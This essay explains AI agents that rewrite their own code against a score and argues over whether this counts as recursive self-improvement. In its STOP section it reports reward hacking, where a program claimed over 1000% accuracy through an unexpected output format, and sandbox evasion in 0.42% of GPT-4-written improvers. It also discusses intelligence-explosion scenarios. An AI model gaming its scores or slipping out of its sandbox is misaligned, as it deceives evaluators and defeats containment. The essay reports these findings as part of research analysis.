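# AI systems that rewrite their own code against a score: whether this is recursive self-improvement, and what it means for risk

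## What happens when an AI system rewrites code against a score?

A self-rewriting AI system is a program that uses a language model to edit its own source code, runs the edited version on a set of test tasks, and keeps the edit if the results are good enough. It then repeats the process from whatever version it kept. Most of these systems do programming work, because a machine can easily check a program by running it. Interest in them goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects that argument to today's talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI). A program that repairs its own file editor does improve itself, in some sense, but it is very far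 from the machine Good described.

### Models, harnesses and scores

A foundation model is a large trained model, such as Claude or GPT, that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A system that only calls the model cannot change its weights, so for that system they are "frozen". By itself, the model cannot open a file, run a command or recall what it did an hour ago. The harness, which is ordinary code, does these things. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, and sends back the results. A model and a harness together form an agent.

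*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around them. The paper calls Σ the scaffold, a common synonym for harness. This notation makes it easy to distinguish changing only the weights from changing only the scaffold.

A harness can be a large program. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides its work into four jobs. It selects what the model sees, for instance by shortening old messages when a session grows long. It steers the run, which includes detecting that the agent has tried the same failing command five times. It turns the model's text into shell commands and file edits. And it checks the work before the agent may stop, usually by running tests. The paper cites evaluations in which one model was placed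 in different harnesses, and its failures depended on the harness, not the model family. The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that users pay for) per solved task could differ tenfold. So a system can gain a good deal from edits to ordinary code, without any training.

The loop also needs a scoring function, an automatic test that gives each version of the program a number. For a coding agent, this is typically the share of tasks on which its code passes the tests. Other loops use the speed of a program or the error rate of a small trained model. Many scoring functions return more than a number. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the grader returns a score with a test log or an explanation of the grade. A score of "14 out of 50" alone gives an agent very little help in deciding what to fix. *Recursive Self-Improvement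 in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the test in its definition of self-improvement, where a version is "better" only in the sense that some evaluator rates it higher.

A loop can learn the quirks of its own test. Shah and Kathrotia describe one unrestricted search that reached the highest score on its development tasks but brought almost no gain on tasks from elsewhere, and more than doubled the tokens used per task. So it is important to check whether gains carry over to a held-out test, a set of tasks that plays no part in choosing versions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) did this with HumanEval+, a collection of short Python problems. They used 16 problems to fit a rule for predicting which edits would help and 48 to steer the search, and took their reported scores from the other 100.

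### The loop

With these parts in hand, the whole procedure fits in six lines.

```
archive = [the starting version]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick a version from the archive
    child  = copy the parent and let the improver change it
    score  = run the child on the test tasks
    keep the child in the archive if it passes the rule, else discard it
```

The improver is the part of the system that proposes and writes the change. The archive stores earlier versions. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay from June 2026, summarizes the field in four lines much like these. According to the essay, systems differ in what changes, what judges the change, and the rule for accepting it. This is slightly oversimplified, but it is a good guide to the design choices.

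These systems differ in how they pick which version to change next. The simplest keep only the best version so far and always start from it. Others keep a larger archive and sometimes return to a mediocre version, on the theory that a change that scores badly now may lead to something good later. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) picked versions roughly in proportion to their scores, but lowered the odds for those that already had many offspring, and gave every stored version some chance of selection.

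Systems also differ in which edits they accept. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts an edit only if performance doesn't drop under a fixed test protocol. Zhang and colleagues kept any version that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower, because a version that can't edit code can't produce a successor.

The model itself may retain nothing between rounds. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), each iteration started a fresh session, and information carried over only through files saved in git, the standard tool for recording versions of code. This setup is fairly typical. When a system with frozen weights is said to have "learned" something, the learning consists of text and code on a disk.

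The system usually cannot edit the six lines themselves. Zhang and colleagues let their agent edit its own code but not the procedure that managed the archive and selected parents.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent, version 0, is tested on 50 programming tasks and solves 10. Its harness has an editing tool that can only replace whole files, so the model must retype a 900-line file to change one line. The logs of the 40 failures show that the model repeatedly fixes the bug but accidentally drops a line elsewhere. Version 0 receives these logs, its own source code and an instruction to propose one improvement. It writes a tool that replaces a given piece of text and leaves the rest of the file untouched. The resulting agent, version 1, has the same model and weights, plus about sixty new lines of Python. It solves 14 of the 50 tasks, so the loop keeps it.

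In the next round, version 1 does the editing. It has to change its own source code without damaging the rest, and it now has the better tool for that job. Suppose it adds a step that runs the tests before the agent hands in its work, and version 2 solves 17. Version 0 might have tried the same change but broken the file while making it.

Zhang and colleagues started their agent with a shell and a tool that replaced entire files. Among other changes, the agent added an editor that could view selected lines and replace selected strings.

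Version 1's rise from 10 to 14 may be partly luck, though, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Language models answer with some randomness. If an unchanged agent averages 10 out of 50 and has the same chance of solving each task, its score has a standard deviation of nearly three tasks from run to run. Running both versions on 100 held-out tasks would help show whether the improvement is real. A result of 20 against 21 would be discouraging, and 20 against 29 much less so.

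The other difficulty is that a real gain on the tasks can leave the system no better at improving itself. If version 0 had ignored the editing tool and instead added a paragraph to its prompt about a peculiarity of C++ that several of the 50 tasks happen to involve, the new version might also have solved 14, and the score and the loop would have looked the same from outside. But the harness is in Python, so the new version would be no better at editing it than the old one, and the change would not help with the next round of rewriting.

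Zhang and colleagues expect coding agents to be an exception. Rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task, they reason, so an agent that scores higher on coding tests should also be better at rewriting its own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) gives a similar motive more cautiously, saying that later steps may draw on the gains in coding ability, "hopefully compounding".

### Four things a loop can rewrite

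The six lines do not specify what kind of program is in the archive, which causes a lot of confusion about "self-improving AI". Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in the phrase is, and the answer depends on what the loop rewrites.

An AI system may rewrite only its answer to a task. For example, an agent writes a fix for a bug, runs the tests, and tries again when they fail. The fix improves, but the agent doesn't change, so it is no better at the next task. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay from August 2026, calls this plain iteration and warns that it is easy to mistake for learning.

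A loop can also rewrite a program other than itself. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, the model Claude Opus 5 worked over repeated rounds on a separate solver for a given task, and a separate scorer then tested each round's saved solver on held-out data. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also mostly rewrites other programs. It mutates them and keeps the ones that score best, and it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications where the earlier method needed 49. The matrix result is a mathematical discovery, but it does not by itself make AlphaEvolve better at inventing methods.

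The program being rewritten may itself be an agent, separate from the one that rewrites it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* does not call an earlier design "self-improving" because a fixed meta agent kept rewriting a separate agent that did the tasks. By that standard, many "self-improving harnesses" would not qualify. Shah and Kathrotia list more than a dozen systems that evolve a harness, and in most of them an outside coding agent writes the edits.

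When an agent edits its own harness, it runs on the edited code in the next round. This happened in the invented example, where the agent that wrote the second change had the same weights as the one that wrote the first, but different tools.

Finally, a loop can rewrite the code that trains a model. In the best-known small example, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent changes a training script, trains a small model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's error on validation data falls. In about 700 experiments, it found about 20 changes that also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the training time needed to match the quality of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a similar problem, using ten research code repositories and allowing four hours on a graphics processor for each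 attempt at a better training algorithm. Agents sometimes succeed, but not reliably.

Only edits to the agent's own harness or to training code can change the system itself, and edits to training code do so only if the improved code is then used to train the model that the agent calls. Autoresearch does not meet this condition, because the small model it trains is not the model that runs it. AlphaEvolve came closer with a 23% speedup of a piece of low-level code used to train Gemini, Google's own foundation model.

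Most published systems that rewrite themselves edit the harness and leave the weights frozen, largely for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues left training a foundation model to future work because it takes enormous computing power. A harness edit takes effect at once, and Ren and colleagues note that it is also easier to undo. A system with frozen weights can still change, but Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) points out in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that rules on AI self-improvement often check only whether anyone has retrained the model. A loop that rebuilds the harness every night would pass that check.

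### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). The organisers of a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, wrote that RSI is "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems", and their first example was agents that rewrite their own codebases or prompts. Wen (2026) argues in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. In a separate survey, Chen and colleagues attribute a large share of the gains in this area to "better engineering" and not to anything recursive.

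Shah and Kathrotia formalise the problem as a search among all possible harnesses h for the one with the highest expected score, subject to a limit on token cost and to the condition that h does no worse than the starting harness on a separate set of validation tasks. The sceptics' case is easiest to see here, because this is an ordinary search problem with no term for who proposes h, which could be a human engineer, a random mutator or the agent itself. People who see an early case of RSI think this omission matters a great deal, since version 1 wrote version 2 in the invented example. Those who see automated search on a fixed test point out that the 50 tasks never changed, and ask whether version 1 was any better than version 0 at finding the next improvement.

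## What counts as recursive self-improvement?

Knowing whether version 1 was better than version 0 at finding the next improvement would settle the dispute only among people who share a definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), and most don't. Some would say the hypothetical agent qualified as soon as it ran on code it had written. Others would reserve the term for an AI that trained its own replacement with no human directing the work. They disagree partly because the term became important through an old argument about a very different kind of machine.

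### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it. Set out step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
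4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that such a machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how people could control it.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. The difficulty is the word "better" in step 3. Steps 1 and 2 show that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself. For that, Good also has to assume that the first ultraintelligent machine was roughly the best that people could build. A designer far above human level should then be able to design a better one. Step 3 still fails if being a better designer only means reaching the same designs in a tenth of the time, or if the first machine is already close to some limit on what any design can do.

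Step 4 requires more added assumptions than step 3. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states what Good left implicit, that the process repeats: the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. But repetition is not enough for an explosion either. Suppose the second machine beats the first by 10 points, the third beats the second by 5, the fourth beats the third by 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Even if every machine designed a better one forever, the total gain would never reach 20 points.

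The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall pointed out a related gap in 2007. Even if humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another at the same level, it doesn't follow that either humans or the AI could improve themselves without limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to reach a similar conclusion, that Good's explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or if the process has to wait for something it can't speed up. Good gave a decent reason to think an explosion possible, but "unquestionably" was too strong because his argument depends on a premise about returns that he left out.

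The argument also applies only to a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, so it gives no reason to expect much from a lesser machine that edits its own tools. The paper's abstract states that designing the more capable machine would require understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and most of the rest of the paper is about a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory. Good didn't imagine reaching that machine by trial and error against a test.

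### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the program's access to its own code central to the idea. In a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI* (1999), he claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Another list member, Rob Harris, had asked how anyone would make a program "understand" something. Today, a coding agent that reads its own harness and repairs a fault there understands that code, at least in a practical sense.

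*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length plan for building benevolent AI, defined a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and think it may have originated there.

In the 2001 book, Yudkowsky observed that a cautious forecaster and a cautious engineer make opposite assumptions. Someone forecasting the income from a toll bridge assumes that few cars will come, while the engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them heavy trucks. For AI, the cautious forecaster assumes that self-enhancement needs human help, can't take off without near-human intelligence, and then takes months or years. The cautious safety designer assumes that a self-modifying system with no general intelligence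 could begin open-ended self-improvement, and that the last stretch to superintelligence could take weeks or hours. Yudkowsky also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, so the short timeline was more than a safety margin. But his suggestion that a fairly stupid self-modifying program might start the process was a precaution, not an observation about any existing program.

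By 2008 Yudkowsky was using the word "recursive" more strictly. His essay from that year, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, gives an example about savings. Someone who buys a single $100 bond uses income to produce more income, but only once. Buying a $100 bond every year is not much better, because an unexpected $10,000 would make no lasting difference to how much the person invests. If someone instead invests half of any new money, each gain enlarges the next investment. On this view, one self-edit that helps with one later self-edit is a start at best.

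Yudkowsky also argued in those years that using knowledge to gain more knowledge is different from a mind redesigning itself. People have used science to do better science for centuries, but their brains have hardly changed. An AI that rewrote the algorithms it thinks with would be changing the source of its discoveries. A harness loop with frozen weights doesn't fit neatly into either case. It rewrites parts of the agent, including the logic that decides what happens next, but most of the thinking happens in a model that the loop can't change. This makes the agent somewhat like a scientist whose laboratory equipment keeps improving while their brain stays the same.

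### Current definitions

Two of the economists who worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues describe the resulting confusion in a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do. They think everyone agrees that RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but people disagree about how much feedback it takes. They cite Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among those who accept any feedback at all. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to produce growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a fully autonomous process.

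Forethought's definition is deliberately inclusive, covering everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it. This means nobody has to name a date on which RSI begins, but the term also excludes very little. Cunningham and colleagues object that if RSI means a technology contributing to its own improvement, it could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. For example, engineers use computers to design computer chips, and smiths used hammers to make hammers.

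In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They write that "we are not there yet" and that it isn't inevitable. Their definition requires the AI to do the work itself, but sets no condition on how fast the successors arrive or how much better they are.

Cunningham and colleagues dropped "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and defined four others. "Feedback loops" exist when a system's current outputs become its later inputs, and AI has had those for a long time. "R&D automatability" means AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means AI systems alone can speed up progress in AI capabilities, even if outside inputs such as human labour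 and training compute don't grow. An "intelligence explosion", in their strict usage, means capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

The last two differ in whether the quantity ever becomes infinite. One that grows as exp(*t*²) keeps speeding up and eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date, whereas one that grows as 1/(*C* − *t*) becomes infinite at time *C*. People who say "explosion" rarely specify which they mean. A real process would run into physical limits before it reached infinity.

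Some researchers don't even require the improvement to last. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, use "self-improving" for any system that does better during deployment by exploiting feedback. This includes systems that update their own state and systems that only use more computing power on a hard question, for instance by sampling many answers and comparing them. A system of the second kind typically ends the session unchanged, so its next attempt starts from the same place and the improvement isn't recursive.

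### Weak, middle and strong

These uses fall into a rough order by how much they require of the system. None of the authors above divides them in quite this way, and the labels serve only to keep different claims separate.

In the weak sense, RSI happens when a retained change alters the system that makes the next change. The invented agent qualifies because it kept its new editing tool and used it to write version 2. An agent that samples fifty answers and discards them all does not qualify. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* used a similar standard to rule out designs with a fixed meta agent.

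In the middle sense, later versions must also be better than earlier ones at producing improvements. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes this as software getting "better at getting better". A loop can meet the weak standard without meeting this one, as the invented agent would have done if its only change had been to add the paragraph about C++ to its prompt.

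In the strong sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI designs and trains its own successors without human direction. Favaro and Clark use the term this way, and of the three senses it is the closest to what worried Good.

The three senses don't nest perfectly, because a process can count as RSI in the strong sense but not the middle one. For example, an AI could train its own successor unaided and produce something better at chemistry but no better at training models. Faster-than-exponential growth is not in the order because it is a possible result of self-improvement, and a process could qualify in any of the three senses without producing it.

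### Four hard cases

An optimising compiler translates source code into machine code and makes that code run faster. If such a compiler is written in the language it compiles, it can be run on its own source to produce a faster compiler. Compiling the source again with this faster version produces the same machine code, because the compiler still applies the same rules, only in less time. Yudkowsky used this example in 2008 as a warning about what doesn't lead to runaway improvement. It counts as one step of recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, because the retained change altered the program that does the compiling, but further runs produce no new change to retain.

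The case becomes more interesting if the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation. A faster version then gets through more of them, so its output really is better. Let *g* be the speed gain over the original, and suppose that each round of compiling yields a gain equal to 20% of the compiler's current speed. Then

*g*(next) = 0.2 × (1 + *g*)

which gives 20%, then 24%, then 24.8%, and never quite reaches 25%. Every version is better than the last at improving the compiler, so this qualifies as RSI in the middle sense. It is also practically over after three rounds. "Getting better at getting better" sounds like the start of something enormous, but in this example it is worth five percentage points on top of the first compilation.

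Automatic tuning of settings isn't recursive self-improvement even in the weak sense, because the tuning program doesn't change. It might try hundreds of combinations of learning rate and batch size, two of the settings that control how a model trains, and keep the best, but this improves only the model. Some evolutionary methods do meet the weak standard, because they adjust their own settings as they run, such as the size of the random changes they make. Yampolskiy counts ordinary parameter tuning as self-improvement but puts recursive self-improvement in a separate class. This distinction seems right for practical purposes, because a tuner can only search the settings that a person chose to expose.

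A loop in which an agent edits its own harness easily meets the weak standard. Whether it meets the middle standard has to be measured, since that depends on whether the edits help with later edits or only with the test tasks. The loop is far from meeting the strong standard, because people wrote the six lines that run it, selected the tasks and trained the model.

The last case is a laboratory where people and AI improve models together. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic suspects this is somewhat too high. Salvaggio describes a later METR assessment, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much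 in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the speedup to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence, so the figure needs some caution.

The whole laboratory, counting its people as part of the system, probably meets both the weak and middle senses, because it builds a model, works faster with it, and so builds the next one sooner. The case is much weaker for Claude alone, because Claude doesn't decide what the next Claude will be.

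How close a system comes to recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, without human direction, depends on which human choices count as direction. In one Anthropic project, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, so most people would hesitate to call the work undirected. Anyone who requires a total absence of human choices, however, may never find a case, since a person has to start the system.

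| Case | Weak sense | Middle sense | Strong sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compiler run on itself | Once | No | No |
| Compiler that is short of time | Yes | Yes, with a ceiling of 25% | No |
| Automatic tuning of settings | Only if the tuner adjusts itself | Usually no | No |
| Agent that edits its own harness | Yes | Depends on measurement | No |
| Laboratory of people and AI | Yes | Probably, for the laboratory as a whole | No |

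### Autonomy without acceleration, and the reverse

Full autonomy and self-sustaining acceleration are different things, though people often conflate them. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers treat full automation of AI research as sufficient for acceleration, and they use models to show that it isn't.

Progress can slow down even under RSI in the strong sense, where no human is involved. Suppose a laboratory's AI takes over all the work, including the choice of research questions, while the laboratory's stock of chips stays the same. The AI needs twelve months to double the efficiency of its training methods, fifteen months for the next doubling and twenty for the one after that, because the easy ideas have gone and being a somewhat better researcher doesn't make up for it.

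Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers and a fixed stock of chips. The researchers choose every project and check every result, and the AI does the rest of the work. The doublings take twelve months, then nine, then seven. Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires human labour to stay constant but not to be absent. This laboratory meets that definition because neither its staff nor its computing power has grown, but it is not an example of RSI in the strong sense.

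Favaro and Clark describe a future like the second, more familiar laboratory, in which humans keep setting research directions and judging results while efficiency gains compound. They argue that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, a conservative reading of their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person steers much more work. That inference is a bit quick, since a laboratory that buys more chips every year can speed up for that reason alone. Anyone who wants to call the acceleration self-sustaining must first subtract the effect of growth in outside inputs. But Favaro and Clark are right that AI progress could become very fast while people still make the decisions.

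Autonomy can also mean either that AI could do the research without humans or that it already does. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI can match human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still keep the humans because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. A government that waited for AI companies to lay off their researchers could miss the moment when AI became able to replace them.

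### Who accepts the label

The label became fashionable in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June of that year, reports that OpenAI saw "early signs" of RSI in current systems and that the Japanese company Sakana AI had opened an RSI Lab. Many of the sceptics it cites distinguish agentic coding, in which human engineers organise and judge the work, from continuing self-improvement, in which the agents would manage the whole effort.

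Researchers who build self-rewriting loops still treat full recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a future possibility. Jeff Clune, for example, worked with Zhang and others on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which they presented as a self-improving agent. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that Clune puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. These forecasts make sense only if Clune means something well beyond the loops that already exist. Clune treats full RSI as a forecast despite having a stake in the outcome as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that raised more than $650 million within a few months to pursue it.

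Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, tells Schlak that current systems do not qualify, for two reasons. First, humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, whereas a real self-improver would need only a single instruction, such as to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself. Second, Yang thinks AI is too poor at evaluating its own results, and calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems.

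Yang's point about goals counts against RSI only in the strong sense, because an agent can become better at improving its harness even if a person told it to work on the harness. The point about verification applies more broadly, because a loop that can't tell good changes from bad ones may stall after a single round, whoever set the goal. Self-rewriting coding agents avoid this by using automatic tests to judge changes, so their improvements are only as reliable as those tests. Laboratories have already automated some of this judging. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, which is useful but leaves most of them to be found some other way.

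Salvaggio's objection concerns the word "self". How people draw the boundary around a system affects what they think it can do, and Salvaggio stresses that something has to generate the signal that determines what counts as better. Yampolskiy separately asks in what sense a program has improved *itself* once it has replaced most of its own code.

Yampolskiy's puzzle is less troubling than the question of where to draw the system's boundary. If version 40 shares no line of code with version 0, one can say that a lineage of programs improved, and the wording changes nothing about its speed or danger. If the boundary includes only the harness, the code that rewrites itself is only part of what produces the score. The model that writes each edit is outside, as are the tests that judge it and usually the rule for keeping it. The score can then jump because the company behind the model releases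 a better one, which isn't self-improvement. If the boundary also includes the model, the tests and the people who maintain them, the system clearly improves itself, but the system is then an AI company.

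## How do systems that rewrite their own code work, and what have they gained?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a complete design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change would help, so it doesn't rely on unreliable tests. Later systems replaced the proof with a test, which made them possible to build but removed the guarantee that each change would help.

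### Proof before every change

The Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program, while the other searches for proofs. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its programmers know about the environment, and the utility it should maximise. Utility is normally the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

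*u* = E[*r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The proof searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine. For each program, it looks for a proof that running the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite immediately. A rewrite can replace the learning program, the proof searcher, or the utility function, though a new utility function must be provably better by the standard of the old one.

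If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore already accounts for those later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a bigger one, as long as its axioms are consistent. The proof also accounts for how a change affects all later changes, since the sum includes the rewards they bring.

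The machine may not get better at improving itself. If all its reward comes from pressing one lever as fast as possible, for example, it may delete its own proof searcher to save time.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the design has limits. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so the machine must miss some changes that would help. It also misses any change whose proof is too long to find in time. Some proofs are easy, though. For instance, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to make the change.

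Other proofs could take extremely long to find. The starting searcher tries every short program that might print a useful proof, giving longer ones a smaller share of the time. Schmidhuber proves that this is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If the programming language has 64 instructions and the right proof-writing program is 20 instructions long, the factor is 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but only after the slow searcher had found a proof that the rewrite was worthwhile.

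For a coding agent, nobody knows how to write even the axioms. To prove that a new editing tool will help it fix more bugs, the agent would need axioms that determine what a language model with billions of weights will write when it sees the tool's description, and what kinds of bugs people will ask it to fix. Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool suited to one setup may just confuse the agent in another, and the practical way to find out is to run the agent with the tool.

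Running it is much weaker evidence than a proof, because it covers only some sample tasks.

### STOP: an improver that takes itself as input

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind, the *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, around a language model. In STOP, an improver is a short Python program meant to return a better solution to a task, given an existing solution, a function that scores solutions, and a language model. The researchers wrote the first improver by hand. It prompts the model for several improved versions, scores them all and returns the best.

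The improver is itself a piece of code, so another improver can work on it. All it needs is a score, and STOP uses the average quality of the solutions an improver produces:

*û*(*I*) = average over tasks of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

STOP then runs the improver on its own source code with *û* as the scoring function, and the output becomes the next improver:

*I*(next) = *I*(*û*, *I*, *L*)

The main experiment used a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label showing whether a hidden selection of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. A solution is a program that predicts the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, mean accuracy on 50 fresh puzzles across five runs rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. It fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12% of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of 3% or more.

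In one failure, GPT-3.5 proposed improvers that replaced pieces of text at random, with a small chance for each line. This did little harm to the short solutions for the puzzle, but the improver's own code was longer and so more likely to break. STOP keeps only the current improver, so it can't go back to an earlier one when this happens.

GPT-4's ideas were better. It wrote improvers that kept several good solutions and developed each of them, and others that occasionally accepted a worse solution to escape a dead end. These are standard search methods, but the training data for the version of GPT-4 in the experiment ended in 2021, before researchers published most harnesses that apply such methods to language models.

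Zelikman and colleagues then ran one of the better improvers, unchanged, on five other tasks, and it beat the original improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The prompts during self-improvement hadn't included the bit puzzle, so the improver had little chance to specialise in it.

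The loop also produced shortcuts. One program earned an "accuracy" of more than 1000% by returning its predictions in an unexpected format. In a separate check of 10,000 improvers written by GPT-4, 0.42% contained code that avoided the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. A warning against this in a code comment made no significant difference.

Zelikman and colleagues wrote that STOP was "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model never changed. STOP does meet the weak sense of the term, since each retained improver writes the next one. They also doubted that its harnesses were better than those hand-built by experts.

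### SICA: a full coding agent

STOP could improve a short algorithm, but it couldn't find a bug in a large repository. SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, could do both. In each round, it tests its newest version and stores the results. The best version so far then reads the stored results, chooses one improvement and writes it into its own code.

"Best" here means more than the share of tasks solved:

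*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are averages per problem. Under this formula, solving an extra 10% of the tasks is worth as much as saving $2 or one minute on each. A version that runs out of time on a problem loses half its utility for that problem.

The researchers ran SICA for 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Their main test was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. People have checked that the tasks in this collection are solvable. The share of the 50 tasks that SICA solved rose from 17% to 53%.

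The score rose unevenly. It was 17% again after two rounds, reached 47% in round 9, fell to 27% in round 13, and was 53% and 51% in the last two rounds. With only 50 tasks, many of these swings could be due to chance, but the overall rise is much too large for chance to explain.

But the low starting point makes the improvement look more impressive than it is. Each problem had a five-minute limit, and the first version of the agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, which is slow. Much of the early gain came from faster editing, which helped the agent finish in time. The paper acknowledges this and notes that ordinary SWE-bench results don't reward speed to the same degree. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, the score rose only from 65% to 71%.

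SICA gained very little on hard mathematics and science questions. For these it could call o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length without being prompted to. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% on the mathematics questions and 79% on the science questions, but SICA's first version averaged 76% across the two, so the harness was making the model perform worse. Some later additions were meant to induce step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers suspect that these interrupted reasoning the model was already doing well.

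They also found that early ideas had too much influence. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as focusing heavily on caching open files, its later proposals tended to be variations on it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is designed to avoid getting stuck this way by going back to older versions, including mediocre ones. Zhang and colleagues start it with an archive containing one agent, and it then repeats five steps.

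1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
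5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The odds in step 1 follow an exact formula. A version with score *α* and *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

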